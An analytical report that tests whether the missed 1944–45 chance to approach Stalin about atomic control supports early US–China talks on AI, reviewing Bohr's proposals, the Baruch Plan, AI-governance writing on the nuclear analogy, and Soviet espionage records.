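# Talking to a rival before a decisive technology matures: the 1944–45 atomic precedent and US–China AI diplomacy

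## The argument and the events of 1944–45 behind it

During the Second World War the United States, with British help, built the atomic bomb and kept the work secret from its other main ally, the Soviet Union. A few of the scientists and officials who knew about the project thought this was a mistake. From 1944 on, they urged Washington and London to talk to Moscow about controlling the weapon before it was finished. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was the first and most persistent of them. Neither government made the approach. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August. It did not present a detailed plan for *international control*, the term then used for regulating atomic energy by treaty or through an international authority, to the United Nations until June 1946. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its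 own bomb in August 1949.

Some writers on AI governance read that sequence as a warning to the United States about China. They argue that a country ahead in a dangerous technology should approach its rival about controlling it before the technology works or comes into use. This *early-engagement argument* rests on the claim that 1944–45 contained at least one *missed opening*, meaning a moment when someone proposed approaching Moscow about atomic control and the government did not do so. That claim alone is not enough to establish the argument.

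### The premises and what could test them

1. In 1944–45 there was an opening for an approach to Moscow about controlling the bomb.
2. Using the opening had a real chance of changing the outcome.
3. The opening closed once the United States had built and used the weapon.
4. The position of the United States and China in AI is similar enough for the lesson to carry over.
5. So Washington should start serious talks with Beijing now.

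There was an opening if somebody proposed an approach, the proposal reached a person with the power to act, and that person was free to act. American and British papers can settle whether this happened. Bohr reached the right people, since he met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt. It is less clear that Roosevelt was free to act. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 barred the United States and Britain from revealing information about the bomb to third parties without each other's consent, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*. Churchill objected to an approach, so Roosevelt could not have told Stalin anything of substance without breaking the agreement.

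Those papers are much less useful for the claim that an approach might have changed the outcome. That claim is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if one thing in the past had been different, and it depends mostly on how Stalin would have responded. Soviet archives, historians' rules for assessing counterfactuals, and other cases in which one power proposed talks before a weapon was ready all bear directly on this. The archival evidence has to come from the relevant months, however. The papers from Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* mostly concern United Nations negotiations in the last three months of 1946, more than a year after Hiroshima.

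Even J. Robert Oppenheimer, who shared Bohr's hopes and directed the laboratory that built the bomb, had doubts. In a 1964 lecture, edited by Meade (2023) in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope". He thought that following Bohr's advice might still have done good by freeing Americans of a "rather sleazy sense of omnipotence" and of their delusions about secrecy. That benefit is much smaller than averting an arms race, and anyone who says early talks would have "changed the outcome" should specify which of the two they mean.

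Testing whether the bomb's completion and use closed the opening would involve two comparisons: Soviet conduct before and after August 1945, and arms-control talks that began before a weapon existed with talks that began afterwards. The Soviet comparison is lopsided because Washington made no approach before that August, so there is no earlier response from Stalin to compare with his later conduct.

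Showing that the two rivalries are alike requires present-day evidence: measurements of how far American AI systems lead Chinese ones, the record of thefts and leaks from AI companies, and Chinese policy documents. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, searched the atomic case for lessons about AI and listed many differences. Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments ran and paid for atomic work. AI research is more public and more international, and newcomers can enter the field more easily. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, but verifying what a rival is doing with AI is harder. Zaidi and Dafoe also treat the episode as a single observation whose outcome one large shock could have changed, and they advise learning more from how decision makers reasoned at each step than from how things ended. By that reasoning, the arms race that followed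 is weak evidence that early talks would have prevented it.

The argument concludes that talks should start now, but the history alone does not establish this. Someone may accept every claim about 1944 and still want the United States to lengthen its lead first, or expect talks to give away more than they gain. One can also reject the atomic precedent and favour talks on other grounds. The record of US–China meetings and strategic models of such races also bear on whether to talk now. The two governments had announced a formal AI dialogue by late 2026, so the dispute is now more about what they should discuss, and how seriously, than about whether to meet.

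### A short chronology

The events on which the argument draws took a little over five years.

- **May 1944.** Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark the year before, met Churchill and suggested telling the Soviet Union about the project and opening negotiations on control. By Oppenheimer's account it was a very unhappy meeting, at which Bohr could hardly speak.
- **August 1944.** Bohr made the same case to Roosevelt, for whom he had prepared a memorandum in July. He came away greatly encouraged.
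- **18 or 19 September 1944.** At Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, refused to inform the world about the bomb with a view to an agreement on its control, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. The copy that Churchill, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, later supplied to Washington bears the earlier date, with a marginal correction to the 19th.
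- **30 September 1944.** Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American wartime science, advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the Anglo-American lead would last no more than three or four years, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They proposed free exchange of scientific information and inspection by an international body, but neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal on to Roosevelt.
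- **June 1945.** Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, addressed the Franck Report (1945) to Stimson. They predicted an arms race from "the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon unless nations reached an effective agreement, and they recommended showing the bomb on a desert or barren island before any use against Japan.
- **July 1945.** The United States exploded its first atomic device, in the Trinity test, on 16 July. On 24 July, at the Potsdam conference of Allied leaders, Harry Truman, president since Roosevelt's death in April, casually told Stalin of a new weapon of unusual destructive force; Stalin, whose spies had already informed him, replied that he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.
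- **August 1945.** American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August and on Nagasaki on 9 August.
- **11 September 1945.** Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, proposed a direct offer to Moscow: the United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do likewise. Truman's cabinet received the idea without enthusiasm on 21 September, according to the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control*.
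- **December 1945.** The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers, meeting in Moscow, agreed that the United Nations should set up an atomic energy commission. The Soviets insisted that it answer to the Security Council on security matters, where they held a veto.
- **14 June 1946.** Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had made his negotiator, presented the Baruch Plan for an international atomic authority, with penalties that no veto could block. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote of 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan was a dead letter, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* puts it.
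- **August 1949.** The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, four years after Trinity. The test surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

### Before the test, before Hiroshima and after it

People who say that the United States missed its chance may have any of three periods in mind: the months before the bomb worked, the three weeks between its test and its use, or the time after Hiroshima. The Americans could offer different things in each period, and the Soviets had seen different things, so evidence about one period does not automatically hold for another.

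Bohr made his case in the months before 16 July 1945, when nobody could be sure that the bomb would work. He was refused partly because of what people thought he was asking for. At Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of informing "the world", and *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball 2007) also describes Bohr as pleading for disclosure to the world. Oppenheimer called this a misunderstanding. In his account, Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk to Stalin, or to someone who could speak for Stalin, and would have told the world only after an agreement. The passages that Oppenheimer read out support this account. In March 1945 Bohr wrote that preliminary consultations need only raise the question of what attitude each partner would take if the physics led where it seemed to be leading, so they would not have required sharing a bomb design.

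In this report, the *leader's offer* means what the side that is ahead can give its rival in return for restraint. Bohr proposed mainly a share in the arrangement from the start, with cooperation in science and industry to follow in a more open world. He also gave the reason for haste that advocates of early engagement still use. He warned that waiting until competing preparations were well advanced might give the approach "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", which no great power would accept.

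Kimball suggests several reasons for Roosevelt's refusal without claiming to know which was decisive. Roosevelt had learned by September 1943 that Soviet espionage had penetrated the project, so a disclosure would have told Stalin little, and telling him while refusing to share the information could have started an open quarrel. The weapon was untested, and boasting about it might have weakened Roosevelt's bargaining position if it failed. He also liked to put off decisions until he had to make them. Kimball is harsher when he asks why both leaders pursued short-term advantage when they faced no short-term threat: "Hubris seems the only answer." On any of these readings, they heard the proposal and turned it down, so if this was a missed opening, inattention was not the cause.

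The Potsdam conference fell in the three weeks between Trinity and Hiroshima. In June, Stimson's committee on atomic policy had recommended telling the Soviets about the bomb and its expected use against Japan, and had added that Truman might suggest later discussions on making the weapon "an aid to peace". Truman did the minimum on the first point and said nothing about the second. By then, dealing with the Soviets at first hand had made Stimson doubt that any system of control could work with a police state, and he advised going slowly. Even a fuller conversation at Potsdam would have differed from the one Bohr wanted, because Truman would have been speaking of a weapon he knew worked and was about to use.

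The Franck Report had called for a public demonstration in front of representatives of the United Nations, followed by an offer to renounce the weapon. If leaders thought an agreement unlikely, the report said, the United States had every reason to delay revealing the bomb to lengthen its head start. The report also acknowledged that other nations might already know something of the work, in which case further concealment would only add to mistrust.

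After Hiroshima the leading advocate of an approach to Moscow was Stimson, who had changed his mind more than once. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005) highlights his diary for May 1945, in which he compared the American position to a "royal straight flush" and expected the bomb to be the "master card" in diplomacy. By September he had concluded that the United States could not use the bomb as a lever to change the Soviet system. He admitted that a direct offer was a gamble, since it might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner, but he thought it riskier to go on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", which would deepen Soviet suspicion and spur Moscow to an all-out effort. Five weeks after Hiroshima, Stimson still believed there was an opening and that American conduct would decide whether it closed. Under the third premise, the opening closed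 when the bomb was completed and used, and Stimson's September memorandum is a reason to doubt that the cutoff was so sharp.

Stimson had put special weight on a bilateral approach because he expected the Soviets to take little notice of a scheme debated by a conference of nations. Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, went through the United Nations instead. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Summerscales (2026) describes the Baruch Plan, which came ten months after Hiroshima, as the first formal American proposal for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the plan required a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, while the United States gave up little in the early stages and could have withdrawn partway with little loss. The Soviets responded by demanding that the Americans destroy their bombs before any inspection system was in place, which was just as unacceptable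 to Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

That failure is poor evidence about whether a private word to Stalin in 1944 would have worked. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside control. His remark is good evidence of the Soviet position that autumn, but applying it to 1944 assumes that Hiroshima and a year of quarrelling had made no difference, which is the point in dispute.

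### The AI side of the comparison

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train one by feeding a program enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called *weights*, until it performs well. Anyone with the computer files that contain the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. *Compute* means the specialised chips and processing time needed to train and run such models.

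Compute is the nearest thing in AI to the plants that separated uranium and made plutonium. A model's weights have no close atomic counterpart. A spy who stole a bomb design still needed an industry to produce the uranium or plutonium, but a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the machines to run it.

AI development is also hard to divide into periods like those of 1945. The bomb was first tested on a known date and first used three weeks later. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe already described AI as a major economic technology in use around the world, so "before it works" has no clear meaning until someone names a capability, such as carrying out AI research without human help or disabling another country's defences. Anyone who wants talks before AI becomes decisive has to say which capability would make it decisive and how either government would recognise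 that it had arrived.

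## What AI writers have drawn from the atomic case

Writers on AI who appeal to nuclear history draw on three parts of it. A few study the months in 1944 and 1945 when Bohr and others wanted Washington to approach Moscow. Some take the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a model or a warning. Most of the recent ones cite the test bans, treaties and hotlines that Washington and Moscow agreed on later in the Cold War. Only the proposals of 1944–45 bear directly on the early-engagement argument, because they came before anyone had used the bomb. The Baruch Plan came after Hiroshima, and the later agreements bound two countries that both had arsenals. Those agreements show that bitter rivals can cooperate, but not whether starting talks before the technology works helps.

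These writers supply parts of the argument that a missed opportunity in 1944–45 shows why Washington should approach Beijing now, but the full argument is hard to attribute to any one of them. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, comes closest, but he stops well short of advising Washington to do so.

### Bohr's proposal in two studies of the 1940s

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the years 1944 to 1951 because great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race, and influential Americans considered giving up their country's atomic monopoly. They conclude that a sufficiently disruptive technology can lead people to seriously consider proposals that would normally look naive, though the support may be shallow and brief. They treat Bohr as the first of several people with a plan and note how little he specified. In a July 1944 memorandum, he asked for a complete exchange of information, some guarantee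 of common security and cooperation among scientists. He did not address stages of implementation, verification, raw materials or the fate of existing plants and weapons.

They do not claim that an earlier approach would have worked. They list five "distant counterfactuals" under which international control might have succeeded, including a Soviet Union content with junior status, military parity between the two powers and a successful American strike on the Soviet programme. An approach to Moscow in 1944 is not on the list, but that omission should not count for much because the list concerns the negotiations of 1945–46.

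Zaidi and Dafoe's account of the drawbacks of talks matters more. While negotiations last, a weapon gives its owner less diplomatic leverage. Negotiators may accidentally reveal secrets, such as the American effort to corner the world's high-grade uranium. The public may come to expect an agreement that never arrives, and allies excluded from the talks can take offence. They also cite the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thought Truman lost bargaining advantage by committing the United States to international control in late 1945 before getting anything in return.

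Ord (2022) wrote *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* for people developing transformative technologies in general, and asked them to read the history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map. According to Ord, Bohr wanted to share the weapon with the Soviets before its use to make them partners in a new world order. In hindsight, Ord thinks the plan had "relatively little downside", because Soviet spies already had the secrets and the Cold War was well worth avoiding. But he cautions that nobody can know how much the plan would have helped, and that it may not have been a good idea given what people knew in 1944. His discussion of Bohr offers no advice for Washington and Beijing.

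Roosevelt already knew of the Soviet spying, though not the extent of the losses. So he had some of the information that makes Bohr's plan look low-risk in hindsight, which weakens the reservation about what people knew at the time. But the spying removed only one of the plan's drawbacks. An approach would also have put at risk America's diplomatic leverage and its good relations with Britain, neither of which the Soviets could steal. Ord's "little downside" therefore fits the exploratory conversation that Bohr described in March 1945 better than handing over the weapon.

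Ord also disagrees with Zaidi and Dafoe about whether Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, and the supposed opening depends on the answer. Ord, following the historian Richard Rhodes, writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe, following Finn Aaserud, write that Bohr only thought he had made an impression, and that the meeting mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Roosevelt was known for agreeing with people to their faces and raising his objections later with confidants. The Hyde Park agreement, which came within weeks of the meeting, supports Zaidi and Dafoe's version. If Roosevelt was never persuaded, Churchill was not the only obstacle to taking the proposal to Moscow, and the opening was a good deal narrower than Ord's account implies.

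Later scholarship has tended to merge Bohr's proposal with the plans that followed it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She groups Bohr's appeals with the Baruch Plan and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the official American study behind it, and describes all of them as proposals to surrender the technology to an international organisation. Bohr's memorandum had no such detail. Hatz treats Bohr mainly as a precedent for ambition, since he could seriously propose a radical idea to Churchill and Roosevelt, and people may do the same with radical ideas about AI. She reports no study that uses the failure of Bohr's approach to argue for talking to China before AI matures. Her review did not cover Chinese-language work or works that made no recommendations for AI, so somebody may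 well have made that argument elsewhere.

### The Baruch Plan as model and warning

AI writers have praised the 1946 plan more openly. Manuel (2023), in *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, called it "unprecedented and noble" for the United States to propose United Nations control less than a year after Hiroshima, and she urged governments to be as judicious about military AI. She conceded that China and Russia would probably refuse in the short run, but argued for talks because of what they could achieve even without an agreement.

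The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has a much larger aim. The activist Rufo Guerreschi convened it in July 2024 to seek a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prevent superintelligence and grave misuse and reduce the concentration of power and wealth. The coalition is trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to propose such a treaty jointly with Xi Jinping. Guerreschi wants to move quickly because he sees an opening in the summits planned for 2026, Trump's taste for deals and the unease of some of Trump's advisers; the state of the technology has little to do with it. The organisation is tiny and spends $7,500 a month. Guerreschi lists well-known people who have called for or referred to the Baruch model, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, but says that none of them belongs to the coalition. By his own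 account, Bengio called the plan "an important avenue to explore", which is not an endorsement of a treaty.

Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study summarised by Hatz, treat the same episode as a warning. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance, and they infer that no rival will find a proposal fair if it locks in the leader's advantage. Their argument is more about an offer's terms than its timing, because an early offer with equally lopsided terms could fail in the same way.

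Boudreaux and colleagues also make a point about timing that weighs against early engagement. They contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. They argue that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers could each destroy the other and had a common interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean. On this view, earlier talks might help create that understanding but would be unlikely to produce a treaty.

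### Cold War agreements

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), the best-known call for AI arms control, relies on the record after the 1940s. It cites two earlier proposals as examples of what not to attempt: Stimson's of September 1945, which it loosely describes as an offer to share the American atomic monopoly with Stalin and Churchill, and the plan of 1946, which the Soviets rejected. Kissinger and Allison argue that Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development, and other people's calls for abolition or a global governing body, repeat nuclear proposals that failed because they asked leading states to give up sovereignty. They write that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

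They hope for narrower agreements, like the informal US–Soviet understanding not to interfere with each other's surveillance, the ban on atmospheric tests and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Yet their argument about timing is close to Bohr's. They say restraints on AI have to come before each society builds AI into its security structure, and that the technology is moving too fast for negotiations to take decades, as they did in nuclear arms control. In 2023 they cited experts who expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within about five years. They wanted Joe Biden and Xi to meet privately that November and tell each other how they assessed the risks, what they were doing to prevent catastrophic uses and how they would keep their companies from exporting dangers.

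Kissinger and Allison argue for something like early engagement, but the precedents they cite do not establish the case for it. The superpowers made most of those agreements after both had large arsenals and were frightened by what those weapons could do. Kissinger and Allison want governments to act before AI reaches the equivalent stage, and the Cold War has few examples of that.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) draw on later agreements rather than the proposals of the 1940s. They think the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities, and that governments can limit what states do with software even if they cannot contain it. They suggest a joint US–China statement restricting the use of AI in influence operations, modelled on the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi to renounce cyber theft of intellectual property. They would also adapt the US–Soviet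 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which requires warning of dangerous manoeuvres, to cover dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. Both measures are much easier to offer a rival than a share in a monopoly, because neither would require anyone to stop building AI.

*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, April 2025) urged Trump to strike an AI deal with China, citing Cold War arms control, non-proliferation and crisis hotlines as precedents. Writing for AI Frontiers, Brundage and Werner added that Washington should reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Chinese government's authority, a condition not found in those precedents.

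Several proposals in 2026 stopped short of a treaty. In January Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, argued in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that neither country should race ahead without engaging the other. He drew on his experience of negotiating with Beijing, which gives a practical reason to begin early that does not depend on the 1944 precedent. Even a sentence about keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would oppose, took more than a year to negotiate.

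*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, *Foreign Affairs*, April 2026) proposes a narrow technical dialogue rather than a safety pact. The two countries would compare ways of testing models for extreme dangers, such as help with engineering a pathogen, and ways of building safeguards against them. They would not share the exact techniques that make a model misbehave or anything that requires access to its inner workings. The proposal is urgent partly because, according to American government research, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models did. Knight and Singer cite a nuclear precedent, in which American scientists shared with the Soviet Union, at the height of the Cold War, ways of preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Their other example is gene editing, where China moved its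 rules towards international standards after one of its scientists announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins.

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) in May, Singer called for a conversation between the US and China that he said had previously been impossible. He argued that both sides now took the most extreme risks seriously, and that the Shanghai AI Lab had run its own tests for them. His argument supports talking promptly, but it also implies that an approach can come too early. If Beijing had to recognise the danger first, talks a few years earlier would have had little common ground to build on.

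Another difficulty with the Cold War precedent is that American writers present arms control as proof that rivals can manage a danger together, while a Chinese listener may hear a story about a rival that negotiated and later collapsed. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), published that same month, Mark Beall recalled telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark, passed on by an advocate of a deal. In August, GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) again relied on the example of rival powers containing nuclear and cyber threats.

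Some writers who look to the Cold War question whether talking sooner is better, or whether limited agreements are enough. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* draws its lesson from the failed Paris summit of 1960. John F. Kennedy said a month later that the United States had not been prepared for any such negotiations. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* doubts that isolated agreements between adversaries will be enough for AI, and argues for deep economic, cultural and scientific engagement that would let each country see more of what the other is doing.

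Hatz noticed that the research literature has made the same shift in focus from the 1940s to later decades. Earlier studies often examined the discovery of fission and the first attempts at control, while more recent ones tend to look at deterrence, inspection agencies and treaties. She links the change to AI's rapid development and suggests that the most relevant comparison may be changing faster than scholars can study it.

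### Where the comparison breaks down

Nearly all these writers admit that AI is unlike the bomb in important ways. Zaidi and Dafoe's list, drawn up in 2021, is the fullest:

| | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments paid for it and controlled it | Companies lead and will probably press on whatever governments do |
| Knowledge | Basic science widely known, technology secret | Largely public and international |
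| Spread | A few sites, unclear economic value | Many industries worldwide, lower barriers to entry |
| Perception of risk | Easy to see how the weapon is dangerous | Accident risks are subtle, theoretical or fantastic-seeming |
| Safety | Bombs and reactors do not adapt | Complex adaptive systems are harder to manage |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect tests, and the supply chain is easier to control | Harder on both counts |
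| Strategic value | Levels off once a country can be sure of striking back | No obvious levelling off |
| Recent experience | A world war and two destroyed cities | Harm may not be visible before governments have to act |
| Great powers | Former allies with incompatible systems and little information about each other | Less zero-sum relations, more information |

The judgement in the last row dates from 2021 and is the most open to challenge. Klyman and Piliero add that no clear line separates peaceful from harmful AI. A nuclear power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but the same AI system may help one person design a drug and another make a neurotoxin. They also count 51 notable models built by firms in 2023 and only two built by governments, so any restraint a president offered would mostly have to come from companies. They propose borrowing from the Outer Space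 Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do. They see one helpful similarity in that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of AI computing power.

Nuclear weapons lost some of their marginal value once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, so each gave up less by limiting how many it had. If further advances in AI never lose value in this way, waiting for a similar balance could mean waiting indefinitely, which favours starting talks early. But each side would also have more to lose by holding back at any stage.

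AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which is a problem for advocates of early talks. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, radical plans for atomic control got so far in 1946 because the public and the elite feared the bomb, a terrible war had discredited ordinary politics, new international institutions were being founded, and the atomic scientists had become famous enough to lobby. Most of these conditions were missing in the summer of 1944, when Bohr could make his case only in private to two leaders. Approaching a rival before the technology is used may look less coercive, but political support for far-reaching control may appear only after it is used. Klyman and Piliero hope policymakers will regulate AI without such a catastrophe, but their precedents do not show how.

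### Reasons for acting early

As Boudreaux and colleagues read it, the Soviet response to the Baruch Plan lends some support to Bohr's own reason for making an early offer, which was that it signals good faith. But the response cannot show that Stalin would have trusted an earlier offer. Bohr's reason also applies imperfectly to AI, because Washington would be approaching Beijing while restricting exports of advanced chips.

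Two further reasons would strengthen the case for early talks, though none of these writers develops them. The first is that two countries may accept a rule more readily while neither knows which of them it will favour. This hardly applied in 1944, because the American programme was far larger than the Soviet one. Ord puts the Soviet programme of 1943 at about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, while the American one at its peak employed a thousandth of the US population. The eventual winner in AI is less obvious, so the reason applies more strongly there.

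The other argument for talking early is that a young programme has fewer people with a stake in continuing it. The atomic case is a counterexample, because the American programme was enormous before it had produced anything. Ord quotes Leo Szilard, a physicist who tried to prevent the bomb's use, recalling that James Byrnes told him Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. The AI industry has also had many people with such a stake for some time. In 2023 Kissinger and Allison described its leading companies as locked in a "gladiatorial struggle".

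The remaining reason is that talks can be useful even if they fail. Manuel notes that almost two decades separated the American proposal of 1946 from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but she argues that early efforts are not wasted. In her view, officials and experts get to know one another and discover mistaken assumptions, and repeated meetings give them a rough idea of which uses everyone considers unacceptable. She does not show that the 1946 talks contributed to the treaties of the 1960s in any of these ways. Hydrogen bombs and the Cuban Missile Crisis, which came in between, may explain those treaties better.

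RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) has firmer evidence for a more modest claim. Earlier engagement helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on nuclear safety, while the lack of it hindered US cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour sharing. If AI is similar, some contact now may make cooperation possible later. That is a stronger reason to keep experts and officials in touch than to make a grand offer that the other side will probably refuse. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had lost hope in international control and was negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviets were doing much the same while trying to learn about the American programme. Such talks give neither side much practice in cooperation.

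## What Soviet archives show about spying and Stalin's decision

Two objections to the argument for early engagement concern the Soviet side. One is that Soviet spies had already taken the secret, so Roosevelt and Truman had little left to reveal. The other is that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb and no conversation would have changed his mind. The Soviet government published almost nothing about its programme for decades, so outsiders could only guess at either point until the late 1980s, when surviving participants began to talk and some of the archives opened.

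David Holloway, a historian at Stanford University, drew on both for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which most later accounts build on. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he thought that the many Russian documents released since the book would change some details but not the fundamental story.

### What the spies sent

By the autumn of 1941, Soviet intelligence knew that British physicists had concluded an atomic bomb was feasible. Roosevelt first heard this at about the same time. The physicists' committee had reported in July that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium (uranium with an unusually large share of the isotope that splits most readily) and that the work might take two or three years. An agent in London got the report to Moscow by October. Holloway identifies him as John Cairncross. *The Nuclear Age* (Bischof 2010), a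 review of Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's book *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, attributes that year's leak to Donald Maclean. Both men belonged to the Cambridge Five, a ring of well-placed Britons who spied for the Soviet Union.

Moscow did nothing with the report. The German army was advancing on the city, and a weapon that might exist in three years could not help stop it. Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the secret police and foreign intelligence, also thought the London agents' material was too good to be genuine. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes an intelligence officer's recollection that Beria suspected disinformation from the start and thought the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work that had no future.

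The most useful material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team who went to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in 1944. Fuchs reported that plutonium was harder to use in a bomb than uranium, because some of its atoms split spontaneously and could start the reaction too soon. Soviet physicists had not known this because they had no plutonium to experiment on. He also described the American solution, *implosion*, in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium until it detonates, and supplied a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions.

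Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also spied at Los Alamos. Historians long thought that they and Klaus Fuchs were the only spies there. Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes later identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer, an engineer codenamed Godsend who passed on design information between 1944 and 1946, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). There may be more, since the Federation of American Scientists (1994) supposed that perhaps ten Western scientists who had helped the Soviets were still unknown. Spies also penetrated several sites besides Los Alamos, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), an official American history.

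Historians only partly know how much written intelligence reached Moscow. In the early 1990s the KGB, the successor to Beria's service, gave Russian historians of science about 300 pages that it had chosen to release. The historians prepared most of them for publication in 1992, but Russia's atomic ministry had the journal issue withdrawn. It feared that two of the documents might breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Holloway recounts in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994). One was a report, based on Fuchs's information, that described the design of the plutonium bomb in detail, and officials thought it could still help somebody build one.

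Bohr came under suspicion after the archives opened. Pavel Sudoplatov, who headed the department that collated atomic intelligence in 1945–46, alleged in his memoirs that Bohr and Oppenheimer had knowingly passed secrets to Moscow. Holloway considers the charge dubious. A Soviet physicist did visit Bohr in Copenhagen in November 1945 with a list of questions, and Beria reported the answers to Stalin. But Bohr disclosed nothing beyond the Smyth Report, the American government's account of the Manhattan Project, published that August. The episode does not support the suspicions that led Roosevelt and Churchill, meeting at Hyde Park, to order enquiries into Bohr.

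By July 1945 Beria's agents had told him that the Americans would soon test a plutonium device. They gave the date as 10 July, six days too early, and expected a yield of 5 kilotons, well below what the bomb produced. Stalin probably received this information shortly before he left for Potsdam. It is less clear whether he knew that the Americans meant to use the weapon on Japan. According to Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's book, Fuchs reported the plan, but in 2018 Holloway said that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of it. His 2018 statement deserves more weight because far more of the record was available by then. So although Soviet leaders already knew a great deal about the bomb, they may have known very little about how the Americans intended to use it, and an American approach could have addressed that.

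### What the stolen material was worth

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, first saw the intelligence in the autumn of 1942. He concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. He told one of the officials responsible for the project that the material gave him important guidelines for research and let him bypass many laborious phases of the work. He could not tell most of his scientists where it came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and they did the work independently. Some assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

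He had physicists who could use what he gave them. In 1941, before the German invasion interrupted their work, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction. They did this without help from spies, starting from a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in an English journal the year before. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper to reach the similar conclusion that started the British programme.

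Carnegie Quarterly reports estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the West. It tested one in August 1949, which suggests that spying saved it roughly two or three years. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. These figures are uncertain because the project lacked other things besides a design.

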